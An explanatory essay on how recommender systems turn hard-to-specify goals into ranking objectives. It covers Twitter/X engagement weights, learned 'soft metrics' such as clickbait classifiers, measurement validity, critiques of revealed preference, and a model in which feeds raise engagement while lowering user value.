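# Data as a Soft Metric for Hard-to-Specify Goals in Recommender Systems

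## What it means to let data state the goal

A recommender system is software that chooses which few items a particular person will see from a very large stock. Social media feeds, music and video services, news aggregators and online shops depend on them. They differ from search engines mainly in that the user does not have to ask for anything. This matters for news because, as *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) points out, people cannot search for events they have not heard of.

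To choose which items to show, a recommender system needs a number for each so that it can compare them. Designers used to describe that number as "relevance". Users, creators and the companies themselves now also want feeds to leave people satisfied, support their well-being, encourage healthy conversation or give little-known musicians a fair hearing. Nobody has a formula for any of these goals. A feed that stops maximising clicks and comments still needs an objective, and Stray and colleagues ask what it should be. A common approach is to use data in place of the missing formula. The operator collects records of what people did, their survey answers, or judgments by human labellers, then fits a statistical model to this data and uses the model's output to guide the ranking.

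The first recommender systems relied on ratings that people gave explicitly. GroupLens, a mid-1990s system for Usenet discussion forums, let readers rate posts with a single keystroke and predicted each reader's ratings from those of similar readers. Netflix began with star ratings. But most people would not rate everything they read or watched, according to *Beyond Engagement*, Partnership on AI's account of a workshop the non-profit held in September 2020 with 40 researchers, product managers and others. So designers turned to data that people produce anyway, at first clicks and purchases, and later also comments and viewing time.

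### How a recommender ranks

Most large platforms rank in roughly the same way, and Twitter (now X) documented its version in unusual detail when it published much of its code on March 31, 2023. According to the engineering post that accompanied the code, the system first gathers about 1,500 candidate posts for each request from a pool of hundreds of millions, on average half from accounts the user follows and half from accounts they don't. A neural network with about 48 million parameters then estimates the probability that the user will respond to each candidate in each of ten ways, such as liking it, reposting it, replying to it or reporting it to the moderators. A formula combines these ten probabilities into a ranking score, and the system sorts the candidates by that score. It then applies filters and adjustments, for instance to stop one author from filling the screen.

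The formula is a weighted sum:

score = w₁ × p₁ + w₂ × p₂ + … + wₙ × pₙ

Each p is the predicted probability of one kind of response, and each w is the weight the operator gives it. According to Partnership on AI, the weights reflect how strongly each kind of interaction is thought to signal value, and the sum measures engagement, meaning behaviour that occurs in normal use of a platform and is thought to correlate with value to someone.

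Twitter was the first major social media platform to publish its engagement formula, according to Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*. Engineers change the weights often, so they keep them outside the code, and Twitter revised the published file soon after the release. *Awesome Twitter Algo*, Brigadir and Boykis's annotated guide to the code, gives a reply's weight in the first version as 27. *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*, from Landian News, gives it as 13.5 in the revised version. The two lists agree on the weights for a like (0.5), a repost (1), a reply that the post's author then engages with (75), negative feedback such as muting or blocking (−74) and a report (−369).

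Take two posts and, to begin with, only likes and replies. For post A the model predicts a like with probability 0.10 and a reply with probability 0.01. For post B it predicts 0.04 and 0.03. With the revised weights:

- Post A: 0.5 × 0.10 + 13.5 × 0.01 = 0.185
- Post B: 0.5 × 0.04 + 13.5 × 0.03 = 0.425

B ranks first, although the user is two and a half times as likely to like A. The order depends on the weight of a reply, w. A scores 0.05 + 0.01w and B scores 0.02 + 0.03w, so B leads whenever w is above 1.5. An operator who gave a reply the same weight as a repost would show A first. The negative terms can also reverse the order. If the model predicts a 1 in 200 chance that the user will mute or block the author of B, B's score drops by 74 × 0.005 = 0.37 to 0.055, well below A's.

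The weights multiply predicted probabilities, and rare actions have small probabilities, so a weight alone doesn't show how much Twitter valued an action. Many people read the weights that way, however. CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from a research centre at New York University, summarised the first version as making a reply worth 27 retweets. Brigadir and Boykis found no explanation in the release of how Twitter had chosen the numbers. According to a partial explanation in Twitter's documentation, quoted on the web page *Engagement Weight Calculator*, engineers first set the weights so that each kind of engagement would contribute a nearly equal amount to the score, and later adjusted them to improve the platform's metrics. If users reply once for every 27 likes, then weights of 13.5 for replies and 0.5 for likes make the two terms equal on average, and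 the ratio doesn't measure the value of a conversation. The later adjustments do reflect a judgment about what served the platform's metrics. Brigadir and Boykis also noted that the formula treated friendly and hostile replies alike unless the reader went on to mute, block, hide or report.

These numbers are now out of date, because X published a rewritten system on January 20, 2026. X claimed in the documentation to have removed "every single hand-engineered feature", according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. A transformer (the type of neural network behind current language models) derived from the chatbot Grok now predicts responses from the user's history. Researchers quoted in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) objected that the release was not transparent in a way that would help them understand the platform.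 The May 2026 documentation, xAI's *x-algorithm*, still described the final score as a weighted combination of predicted engagements, but helloai's *X just open sourced its algorithm* found that the release did not include the weights. X added the working weights on August 13, 2026, according to Antipov (2026), a Russian news report titled *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is 40 times more valuable than a like"). Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reported that X kept some parts private, including the Grok-based systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules.

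The most detailed reading of the August weights is *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through that its author made with the help of AI, so some caution is in order, though it agrees with Antipov on the copied link. It counts about sixty predictions where Twitter had ten. A like still has 0.5. A reply has 5, or 20 for original posts between people who follow each other, and each predicted second of viewing adds 0.004. For the two posts above, again with likes and replies alone, the three published sets of weights give:

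| Weights | Like | Reply | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter 2023, first version | 0.5 | 27 | 0.32 | 0.83 |
| Twitter 2023, revised | 0.5 | 13.5 | 0.185 | 0.425 |
| X, August 2026 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.17 |

X's rewrite removed hand-engineering from the inputs to its model's predictions. The model learns from data what people are likely to do, but X's staff still set the goal those predictions serve by deciding how much each action should count. These weights are still constants in a configuration file.

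### Clickbait and the limits of a formula

Clickbait shows why operators came to want data to state the goal as well. Early news recommenders treated "valuable to the user" as "the user clicked on the headline", which favoured headlines that promised more than the article delivered. Clicks are a fair sign of interest, but according to Partnership on AI, clickbait exists entirely because clicks and value differ.

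The first remedies were better formulas. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov et al., 2021), a collection of cases in which companies changed their recommenders to serve some value, describes two. Yahoo and Facebook used dwell time, the time a user spends on a page before returning to the list of recommendations, because a reader who feels cheated tends to come back quickly. Facebook also compared how often people clicked on a post with how often they shared it, on the assumption that people do not share posts that disappointed them.

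Dwell time and shares per click are both hard metrics, quantities that a fixed, hand-written formula computes from logged events. They are easy to compute, and two people with the same log and formula will get the same number. But each picks up only one symptom of clickbait. A misleading headline over a slideshow of forty slow pages produces a long dwell time, while an honest article about an embarrassing illness may get many clicks and hardly any shares. An engineer can add an exception for each such case, but the list has no obvious end.

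Most large systems, including Flipboard's and Facebook's, therefore moved to classifiers. People label a set of examples as clickbait or not, and engineers fit a model to predict those labels from properties of the items. The model then estimates the probability that each new item is clickbait. The labelled examples take the place of a written definition, so if the labellers had drawn the line elsewhere, the same code would have produced a different measure. This is a soft metric, a measure whose meaning comes from data through a fitted model and which changes when the data changes. "Soft metric" is a descriptive label, not an established term; Stray and colleagues write of "hand-designed" and "learned" metrics.

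Narayanan notes in his essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that two models with different algorithms and the same training data will generally behave much more alike than two with the same algorithm and different data. Someone who wants to know what a soft metric measures therefore has to look at the labels and the instructions behind them, because the source code will not help much.

Stray and colleagues say that recommenders with learned classifiers are more effective against clickbait than those with hand-designed metrics alone, and they attribute this to more human feedback and a more flexible model. They give no figures, so the claim is best read as the informed judgment of people close to the industry. It is plausible for clickbait, where most people agree on the clear cases. For hate speech or misinformation, where the definition is politically disputed, a flexible model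 will reproduce its labellers' judgments, including their errors. The paper also cites evidence that toxicity classifiers misread some utterances in ways biased by race and gender.

Formulas are still used where the concept is simple enough, or where someone is willing to choose a definition. In one of the paper's cases, Spotify called a playlist fair if it contained songs by artists at different levels of popularity. A program can check that without any labels, but an unknown musician might not call the playlist fair. An exact count can also leave the goal unspecified. Partnership on AI describes a News Quality Initiative panel that found 85 of 100 top stories in a feed for Des Moines came from four outlets. The panel called for more diversity of outlets but did not specify what number would be enough.

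Using machine learning does not by itself make a metric soft. Twitter's network used a fitted model to predict likes, but the log shows definitively whether a like occurred, and new data would not change what a like is. In the clickbait case, the model has no logged event to predict, only human labels. Behaviour can play the same role as those labels when a model infers from many actions together how much a user valued an item, which no log records.

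A dwell-time threshold tuned to survey answers is a borderline case between a hard and a soft metric. One of the predicted responses in Twitter's 2023 formula was that the user would open the conversation under a post and stay for at least two minutes. If engineers pick two minutes because it seems long enough to exclude disappointed visitors, the metric is hard. If a news site instead asks some readers whether an article was worth their time, and sets the threshold that best separates the yeses from the noes, the formula keeps the same form but the answers determine the number in it. In a hypothetical example, readers who answered no left after 8, 15 and 25 seconds, and those who answered yes stayed for 40, 60 and 120, so any threshold between 25 and 40 seconds separates the two groups perfectly.

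The tuned threshold is a soft metric by the definition above, because new survey answers would change it without any change to the code. It is a rather poor one, though. If one reader finds the recipe she needs in 12 seconds and another gives up on a long essay after 50, no threshold classifies both correctly. A model with one adjustable number can learn very little from the answers. A model that also considered an article's length and subject could treat recipes and essays differently, and a clickbait classifier is more flexible still. The metric also stops being soft if the site tunes its threshold once and never surveys readers again. It is then a fixed formula, and a publisher who learns the number can pad articles to reach it.

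### From a concept to a changed ranking

Stray and colleagues find the same three steps in all their cases. The first is identification, in which designers notice a bad outcome, such as people repeatedly opening misrepresented videos and leaving after a few seconds, and give it a name and a working definition. The second is operationalization, which means developing a concrete procedure for finding instances of the concept. Staff could review items by hand, but large platforms usually use a model trained on data from human workers or from users who flag spam or answer surveys. The dataset has to keep changing because writers of clickbait change their style and other conditions change too. Partnership on AI notes that a number of models stopped working when COVID changed the economy. The third step is adjustment, in which engineers change the recommender so that users see more or less of whatever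 the model detects.

A company can adjust its recommender system at three points. During training, engineers add the concept as an objective alongside engagement. YouTube's ranking framework, for example, balances engagement objectives against satisfaction objectives. At launch, the company tracks the concept as a headline metric and favours product changes that improve it. A team comparing two versions of the feed would test both on samples of users, measure the share of clickbait in each, and favour the version with less. During serving, the system removes individual items from the pool or moves them up or down according to their classification, sometimes after human review.

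The same classifier can be good enough for one of these uses and too crude for another. A launch decision depends only on the difference between two averages, and mistakes on individual posts largely cancel out if they are equally common in both versions. At serving, a mistake takes an audience away from a particular author, so there is good reason for a person to check. At launch, the danger is that the classifier systematically misses some new form of clickbait, and the company may then approve one change after another that spreads it while the headline figure improves.

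Data enters this process only at the second step, after people have chosen the concept and therefore which problems get a dataset. Stray and colleagues object that this makes the practice reactive. They say companies address problems one at a time, often once they are widespread, and favour the ones that system designers happen to notice. Each round of user research, metric design, labelling and training takes months if not years. A remedy can also create a new problem. For example, switching the metric from clicks to time in the app reduces clickbait but perhaps increases addiction.

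### Where the data comes from

Behaviour is by far the most plentiful source. Twitter reported in 2023 that it served over 150 billion posts to people's devices each day, and users either acted on each one or didn't. The operator needs these logs to run the service anyway, so collecting another million records costs almost nothing. The logs cover nearly everyone who uses the product, and they stay current. But they only record what people did, so the operator has to infer what people valued.

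Platforms can ask about the goal more directly through surveys. Facebook has asked users whether particular posts were "worth your time", and YouTube has asked how satisfied they were with its recommendations. Answering takes time and patience, and users stop responding if they are asked too often, so a platform can ask only a little of each person. Some kinds of people also respond more readily than others, and voluntary surveys rarely follow the same person over time. Partnership on AI reports that voluntary responses had not produced enough data for accurate personal predictions, and proposes paying a panel of users to answer, for instance, one question a day.

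In annotation, people judge items by written instructions, usually for pay. The operator decides how many labels to buy and which items they cover, including items that few users have seen. The price of a label varies widely with the concept. A worker can judge a headline at a glance, but someone verifying a video may have to find and speak to a witness. Platforms spread the cost of such judgments by applying them to whole domains or to near-duplicates of items that fact-checkers have debunked. Most annotators also judge on behalf of others, so they can say that a post looks like clickbait but can hardly say whether a stranger will be glad to have read it.

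In practice, operators combine the sources. A platform trains a model on the few survey answers it has, using behaviour and item properties as inputs, to predict every user's answer for every item. The prediction is then added to the ranking score as a weighted term. Under the revised Twitter weights, posts A and B score 0.185 and 0.425. If the model predicts a probability of 0.6 that this user would call A worth her time, and 0.3 for B, then a survey weight of 1 raises the scores to 0.785 and 0.725, and A comes first. With a weight of 0.5, the scores are 0.485 and 0.575, and B stays ahead. The order changes at a weight of 0.8. Even if the question is a valid measure of what the user values, her answers do not determine the weight, so someone at the company has to choose it.

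## When data counts as evidence of a goal

Psychologists, educators and political scientists have long had to measure things that nobody can observe, and they have developed methods for judging whether a measure is any good. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought those methods to computer science. A construct, in their terms, is something unobservable, such as socioeconomic status or a user's satisfaction with a feed. Every operationalization of a construct, meaning the way it is measured, rests on assumptions about how the construct shows up in the data. Jacobs and Wallach trace many of the known harms of automated decisions to a mismatch between a construct and its operationalization.

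Their simplest example is a person's height. Each reading from a ruler can be written as:

measurement = true value + error

The mean of many height readings approaches the true height if the errors average out to zero. On dating websites they don't, because both men and women overstate their height, men more often and by more. The average from a million profiles would therefore be very precise but too high. Likewise, adding records to a recommender's logs reduces random error but not an error that all the records share.

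### Reliability and validity

A measure is reliable if it gives similar results when nothing relevant has changed. Jacobs and Wallach cite a respected New York teacher whose effectiveness score in a model based on pupils' test results went from 6 out of 100 one year to 96 the next. A platform could check reliability by asking people about the same video twice, a few days apart. Changed answers might mean the question is poor, although tastes also change. For human labels, agreement between annotators also matters. Reliability is not enough by itself, since a count of clicks is almost perfectly repeatable but may be poor evidence of the goal.

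Validity concerns whether a measurement means what people take it to mean. Jacobs and Wallach treat it as a matter of degree and distinguish seven kinds. One is face validity, or plausibility at first sight. A satisfaction score that ranked the videos users report most at the top would lack it. Passing this check is only weak evidence that a measurement is valid. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022) compares the check to a statistical test that can reject a hypothesis but never confirm it.

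A measure has content validity if it captures the whole construct, so checking for it requires defining the construct first. "Popularity bias" broadly means that a recommender favours items that are already well known, but Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences*, found three meanings in the literature: how popular the recommended items are overall, how unevenly the system spreads recommendations over its catalogue, and how far a user's recommendations differ in popularity from what she has chosen before. Recommending only hits to a listener who plays only hits raises the overall popularity of the recommended items, but it matches her taste.

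Even when researchers agree to measure the gap between a user's history and her recommendations, their formula can miss part of it. One common measure compares the average number of plays for songs in her history with the average for songs recommended to her. Suppose half the songs she chooses have 10 plays on the platform and the other half have 990. Recommendations with 500 plays each would match her average, so the measure would be zero, although she never chooses songs with that many plays. Schirmer and colleagues criticise measures based on averages for this reason.

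Content validity also covers how the parts of a measure combine. A weighted sum like Twitter's gives a reply the same weight whether a repost or a block is likely to follow, even though the reply may mean something different in each case.

Convergent validity is agreement with other measures of the same construct. The Chinese short-video company Kuaishou asks some viewers "Are you satisfied with this video?", with the options satisfied, dissatisfied and uncertain. In *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) compared the answers with behaviour. People engaged significantly more than their own average with videos that satisfied them, and significantly less with videos that dissatisfied them. Li and colleagues take this as good evidence for the questionnaire. It does show that people weren't answering at random.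 But the team introduced the questionnaire because it regarded behaviour as a noisy and biased proxy, and Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement with a poorly validated measure can create a false sense of security. The comparison also can't show which is right in the more interesting cases, where answers and behaviour differ.

A measure should also differ from measures of other things, a property called discriminant validity. *When Does a Recommendation Spark Curiosity?* (2026) tests this with films by comparing a computed curiosity score with how curious participants said they felt about each recommendation. The score predicted reported curiosity even after the researchers controlled for novelty and unexpectedness, so it does not only measure novelty.

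A measure has predictive validity if it predicts something related to the construct that was not used to build the measure. This differs from the accuracy engineers usually report, since a model could forecast next week's likes perfectly without measuring satisfaction. If a satisfaction score built from likes and viewing time also predicted who would renew a subscription, that would be evidence that the score measures satisfaction. Hypothesis validity is similar, and Jacobs and Wallach admit that the line between the two is not always clear. A measure has hypothesis validity if it supports what researchers already believe about the construct, for instance that people are less satisfied after an evening of misleading headlines.

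Finally, Jacobs and Wallach count the consequences of using a measure as part of its validity. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2021) applies this to recommenders. It builds a measure of value for Twitter and checks whether the measure's inferences make sense. If more users complain or leave once the platform ranks by the new measure, the designers have reason to revise it. *The concept of validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) defines validity more narrowly. Under its definition, a test is valid if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the results. An accurate measure of loneliness would therefore stay valid even if an advertiser used it to exploit lonely people. An operator deciding whether to deploy a metric has to consider the consequences under either definition, so the disagreement matters less in practice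 than in theory.

### What a soft metric assumes

Applied to a soft metric, these ideas come down to six assumptions:

1. The data responds to the goal.
2. It responds in the same way across groups of people and contexts.
3. It covers every part of the goal that matters.
4. The people who supply it represent the people affected.
5. The relation between data and goal holds over time.
6. The relation survives when the operator uses the metric as a target.

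Although likes seem to depend on the goal about as directly as any behaviour could, some of the variation in them has nothing to do with value. Milli and colleagues point out that people on Twitter also liked posts to bookmark them or to end a conversation. Learning how much of the variation is unrelated to value takes research with users, who can explain why they pressed the button.

A correlation between data and a goal doesn't settle whether the data is evidence of the goal. Suppose people watch more on Saturdays because they have time, and are happier on Saturdays for the same reason. Viewing time would then rise and fall with satisfaction, but a recommender that lengthened viewing wouldn't make anyone happier. The definition from Borsboom and colleagues excludes this case because satisfaction doesn't cause the longer viewing. It also requires the attribute being measured to exist, and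 one can doubt that "healthy conversation" does. A model fitted to labels will produce a score for every thread, even if half the labellers were judging politeness and the other half open disagreement.

**Differences between groups.** A hypothetical news site counts readers as satisfied if they stay on an article for at least 40 seconds. Its younger readers read 300 words a minute and its older readers read 200. In both groups, 70% of readers like the article and finish it, and the other 30% give up halfway.

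| Article | Readers | Time to finish | Time to halfway | Counted as satisfied | Actually satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 words | Younger | 60 s | 30 s | 70% | 70% |
| 300 words | Older | 90 s | 45 s | 100% | 70% |
| 180 words | Younger | 36 s | 18 s | 0% | 70% |
| 180 words | Older | 54 s | 27 s | 70% | 70% |

The groups are equally satisfied, but the metric is much higher for older readers on both articles. On the longer article, it can't show a decline in their satisfaction. It would still be 100% if only 20 in 100 older readers liked the article and the rest gave up halfway.

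The site can fix this without knowing anyone's age by setting the threshold at one second for every six words, which gives 50 seconds for the longer article and 30 for the shorter. This classifies all four groups of readers correctly because the younger readers are less than twice as fast as the older ones. If they were more than twice as fast, an older reader who gave up halfway would stay longer than a younger one who finished, and no common threshold could separate satisfied readers from dissatisfied ones.

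Psychologists call this property measurement invariance. *Do Cross-Group Differences in Life Satisfaction Reflect Measurement Bias or True Differences*, a study of a Dutch national sample, tests a questionnaire for it in stages. The study models a person's answer to each question as a starting level plus a slope multiplied by their satisfaction, plus error. It first checks that the same questions measure satisfaction in every group (configural invariance), then that the slopes are equal across groups (metric invariance), and then that the starting levels are equal (scalar invariance). If all three hold, equally satisfied people give the same answers on average, whichever group they belong to. The 40-second rule fails the second check because older readers' figure for the long article doesn't change with their satisfaction.

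It is less certain that reading speed distorts real metrics this much. In *Auditing Search Engines for Differential Satisfaction Across Demographics* (2017), Mehrotra, Sharma and colleagues studied two weeks of Bing logs, covering 32 million views of results pages by 4 million people. They used four measures of satisfaction, one of which counted clicks that led to more than 30 seconds on a page. Older users did better on all four, but older and younger people search for different things. When the team compared only cases with the same query, results page and final choice of result, the age groups differed much less.

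That comparison kept 1.2 million page views. It excluded searches that did not end with a click and more than 30 seconds on the page, which probably disappointed people most. Mehrotra and colleagues cite mixed evidence on whether reading speed differs with age. Laboratory experiments had found no substantial difference between older and younger readers, but other work had found one for text that mixed relevant and irrelevant material. Differences in what people were looking for probably explain more of the raw gap on Bing than differences in reading speed.

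Jacobs and Wallach describe a clearer failure in American health care, drawing on research by Obermeyer and colleagues. Some programmes looked for the patients who most needed extra help by using a model to predict the cost of each patient's care. Cost depends on access to care as well as illness, and Black patients had very different past costs from white patients with comparable needs. Only 18% of the patients one model selected were Black.

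**Coverage of the goal.** Kuaishou asks users about the video on the screen. Someone could answer "satisfied" forty times in an evening and still regret the evening, and a model fitted to those answers wouldn't capture the regret. Collecting more answers to the same question wouldn't help, but asking about the whole week might. Some goals also don't apply to individual items. Stray and colleagues note that diversity is a property of a set, so an operator can't measure it from separate labels for each article alone.

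Kuaishou shows its question on about 0.5% of video views, and fewer than 2% of those lead to a click, which gives at most one answer per 10,000 views. A large platform can still collect many answers at that rate, so the bigger concern is whether the people who respond differ from those who don't.

The question also appears only after someone has watched for 7 seconds or half the video. Li and colleagues chose this rule so that people would judge something they had watched, but it excludes everyone who left sooner. Suppose 1,000 people see a video, 600 dislike it and swipe away within three seconds, and 300 of the remaining 400 enjoy it. If all 400 answered, measured satisfaction would be 75%, although only 30% of the people who saw the video enjoyed it.

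Volunteers are also hard to reach through surveys. POPROX, a news recommender that researchers run with unpaid participants, relies on surveys partly to learn about users its team calls "passive". *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) reports that very few people engaged with the weekly surveys in POPROX's initial deployment.

**Change over time.** Milli and colleagues observe that when Twitter began to play videos automatically, a video view presumably became weaker evidence that someone wanted to watch. This could happen even if nobody's preferences changed. A model fitted to the old logs would have overrated video until engineers refitted it to new logs, which would also reflect what the recommender had shown.

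**Use as a target.** The last assumption is the hardest to test in advance, because a validation study normally ends before the metric starts to affect anyone. Once school districts used test-based scores to decide whether teachers kept their jobs, schools manipulated the scores and teachers taught to the test. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop reflecting the goal once people aim for the measure itself. A metric can therefore satisfy the other five assumptions at launch and fail a few months later.

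### Nguyen's argument about context

C. Thi Nguyen, a philosopher at the University of Utah, doubts that the right data can exist for some goals. His essay *The Limits of Data* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2024) begins with machine-learning researchers who wanted software to make good art and had measured good art by Netflix engagement hours. Nguyen objected that this might select mainly for addictiveness. The researchers replied that they would gladly use a large dataset with a better measure, but Nguyen thinks it very unlikely that one will ever exist.

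Nguyen argues that institutions collect data so that people with no shared background can combine and use it. The data therefore has to mean the same thing everywhere, which requires categories that anyone with the same training can apply with about the same result. This excludes judgments that depend on long experience or on knowing a particular case. When Nguyen grades an essay, his written comments take account of what the student was attempting and what the two of them have discussed. The letter grade omits this context, which is why a university can average it. Collecting more letter grades would not recover the missing information.

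He adds that the choice of categories serves somebody's interests. The International Classification of Diseases, for example, suits people who want to know about accidents in towns. It has separate entries for falls from a chair, a bed, a wheelchair, a commode and playground equipment, but for falls in nature it has one entry for cliffs and puts everything else under "other".

It is unclear how much of this applies to soft metrics, because Nguyen may have shown only that fixed categories can't express a goal that varies with context, or that no data can. His example of the hide helps separate these two claims. A hide was an old measure of land, the amount an average family needed to live on, so a hide of poor soil covered more ground than a hide of good soil. Centralised bureaucracies replaced it with the acre, which a stranger can measure without knowing anything about the soil.

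A dwell-time threshold is like the acre, a fixed unit that ignores circumstances. A defender of learned measures can reply that a soft metric is closer to the hide, the amount of land needed to support a household, which varied with the quality of the land. When a reader answers that an article was worth her time, she judges it by her own purposes that day and doesn't have to explain them to strangers. The system needs only her answer. A model can then use detailed information about the item and the situation to learn which answers go with which circumstances. Stray and colleagues give the example of the caption "love the way you smell today", which means one thing over a picture of a rose and another over a picture of a skunk. A model that uses both text and image can distinguish the two posts, which a fixed rule about the words would treat alike.

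This reply works well when someone can make the judgment. Most readers can say whether a headline misled them. But judging whether a jazz record is original takes years of listening, and Nguyen points out that such expertise doesn't carry over to video games. A platform could hire experts in each field, but it would get far fewer labels, and they would be hard to compare. Some judgments also come too late, since a person may realise only years afterwards what a book did for her.

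Making labels more reliable can also make the concept they measure cruder. If annotators disagree about clickbait, an operator can raise agreement by telling them to flag every headline that contains certain phrases. They will then agree almost perfectly, but on a much cruder concept. The pressure Nguyen describes therefore affects soft metrics through the annotators' instructions, even when the model is very flexible.

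So the argument is strongest against fixed categories, and much of it still applies where the judgment takes expertise or a long time, but it does not rule out using data for context-dependent goals in general. Nguyen recommends keeping data but balancing it with qualitative methods and with people who know the particular case. He grants that these have their own biases.

### Accuracy and legitimacy

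Two equally accurate measures can differ in whether people have reason to accept them. Stray and colleagues call this legitimacy and warn that two metrics may not be interchangeable even if both correlate strongly with the desired outcome.

Suppose a platform wants to rank news sources by trustworthiness and has two classifiers, each of which agrees with a group of independent reviewers on 90% of sources. Engineers trained one on labels from company staff who followed confidential instructions, and the other on labels from a panel of users who followed public instructions. If the second classifier's ranking halved a publisher's audience, the publisher could read the instructions and argue that it had met the standard. With the first classifier, it could only ask the company to look again. The two classifiers may also make mistakes about different publishers. One might make most of its mistakes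 on small local papers, which the 90% figure wouldn't reveal.

That figure also depends on accepting the reviewers' standard, and when a goal is contested, people often disagree about the standard itself. Jacobs and Wallach illustrate this with COMPAS, software that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Journalists showed that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. Its maker, Northpointe, answered that defendants with a high-risk rating were equally likely to reoffend whatever their race. Researchers then proved that a system like COMPAS can't be fair in both senses when the underlying rates of reoffending differ. Jacobs and Wallach argue that choosing between these senses of fairness is a choice between values, and that presenting it as mathematics hides it from the people most affected.

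However, openness can create pressure to use simple metrics. Nguyen recounts that when Congress worried about favouritism in arts funding, it pushed the National Endowment for the Arts towards ticket sales, a measure that anybody could understand. A platform that wants every outsider to be able to check its metric will face similar pressure to use a simple formula. Taking part in the choice of a metric may give people a reason to accept it even if they can't check every calculation. Stray and colleagues describe a system that matched surplus supermarket food with volunteer drivers and food banks. Representatives of the groups involved helped define its ranking function. Such participation doesn't make a metric valid, since a fairly chosen panel could still settle on clicks.

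## What clicks and viewing time reveal about what people want

Economists have generally trusted what people do more than what they say. If a woman buys tea when coffee costs the same, they infer that she prefers tea, whatever she told an interviewer. They call this a revealed preference, as opposed to a stated one. A recommender that ranks by engagement applies the same idea to clicks, likes and viewing time. If a user watched a video to the end, the operator assumes she wants more like it.

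### The argument, premise by premise

The case for ranking by engagement has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People choose what they value.
2. The recorded choices express judgment, not impulse.
3. A choice means the same thing in every context.
4. Therefore, a system that maximizes predicted choices maximizes value to users.

The first premise fails whenever people engage with something because they dislike it. A user who replies to a post to tell its author he is wrong isn't asking for more posts like it. Users can also choose only among the items they are shown. Someone who watches the least dull of five videos prefers it to the other four, perhaps without liking it much. And clickbait works because users usually have to click before they know what they are getting.

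*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses a bowl of potato chips at a party to illustrate that people may not want more of what they consume. A guest eats nearly all the chips without thinking. A host who judges by behaviour will refill the bowl, although the guest may be hoping that someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right. The paper also cites experiments in which people who stayed off social media were no less happy, and some were happier. This suggests that people use these platforms more than is good for them, although pressure to keep up with friends could explain the overuse just as well as impulse could.

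The third premise matters because operators compare clicks that people make in different circumstances. Suppose 80% of users notice the item at the top of a feed and 20% notice the tenth. If 8% of all users click on the first item and 4% on the tenth, the first looks twice as attractive. Among the users who noticed each item, however, 10% clicked on the first and 20% on the tenth. An operator can measure the effect of position by showing the same items in different places. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) did this in an experiment with 585 people, rotating posts from Reddit's feed of popular posts through different ranks. It also hid upvote and comment counts from some participants, since people may copy what others seem to like. Autoplay, as with Twitter's videos, raises a similar problem, because viewers have to decide to stop but not to continue.

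Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion doesn't follow, because people can make more choices without getting more value. Someone with a dripping tap may learn everything she needs from one six-minute video. She could also deliberately choose to watch a series of five ten-minute videos that leads her to the same repair, and the series would score about eight times as high on viewing time.

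Behavioural data still has advantages. It is plentiful and cheap to collect, and it records choices that require people to give something up. A viewer who spends a minute on a video can't spend that minute on anything else, but she can praise documentaries in a survey without ever watching one. According to *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025), economists tend to rank behaviour above stated preferences because survey answers may not predict what people do and the survey situation may influence those answers.

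A defender can also make the weaker, more plausible claim that operators only need engagement and value to rise and fall together across the content they can choose from, even if not every click expresses a considered judgment. Whether that happens depends on the content, and Kleinberg and colleagues built a mathematical model to work out when it does.

### A model of a user in two minds

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform wants only to make its users happy, so whatever goes wrong in the model comes from misreading behaviour and not from the pursuit of profit. A user sees one item after another. Two decision-makers share control of her: an impulsive one, which they call system 1, and a forward-looking one, system 2. If an item appeals to system 1, she goes on to the next without considering whether to leave. If it doesn't, system 2 decides. System 2 also decides whether to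 open the app in the first place, and it allows for the time she is likely to lose to system 1. The model has four parameters:

- v is the average value of an item to system 2 while it is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever else she could do in the time one item takes.
- q, the span, is the probability after each item that system 2 still wants more.
- p, the moreishness, is the probability that an item appeals to system 1.

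Her session has two phases. The first lasts until system 2 has had enough. If q is 0.75, she has a 1 in 4 chance of being done after each item, so the phase lasts 4 items on average, and in general it lasts 1/(1 − q). Each of these items gives her a net value of v − W. After that she stays only as long as items keep appealing to system 1, which adds p/(1 − p) items on average. She gets nothing from these and loses W on each. Therefore:

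engagement = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

If the second formula gives a negative number, she doesn't open the app, and her engagement and value are both zero.

When p is zero and v stays fixed above W, longer sessions always mean more value, as the revealed-preference argument requires. An increase in p also lengthens sessions, but it lowers value.

### More engagement, less value

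Here are two feeds, with numbers chosen for illustration:

| | Feed A | Feed B |
|---|---|---|
| Value of an item (v) | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Value of the alternative (W) | 1 | 1 |
| Span (q) | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| Moreishness (p) | 0.2 | 0.75 |
| Items she wants | 5 | 4 |
| Further items seen on impulse | 0.25 | 3 |
| **Engagement** | **5.25** | **7** |
| **Value to the user** | **3.75** | **0.2** |

For Feed A, the value is 5 × 0.8 − 0.25 = 3.75. For Feed B, it is 4 × 0.8 − 3 = 0.2. An operator who tested the two feeds against each other would see sessions a third longer with Feed B and launch it, although it gives the user almost no value.

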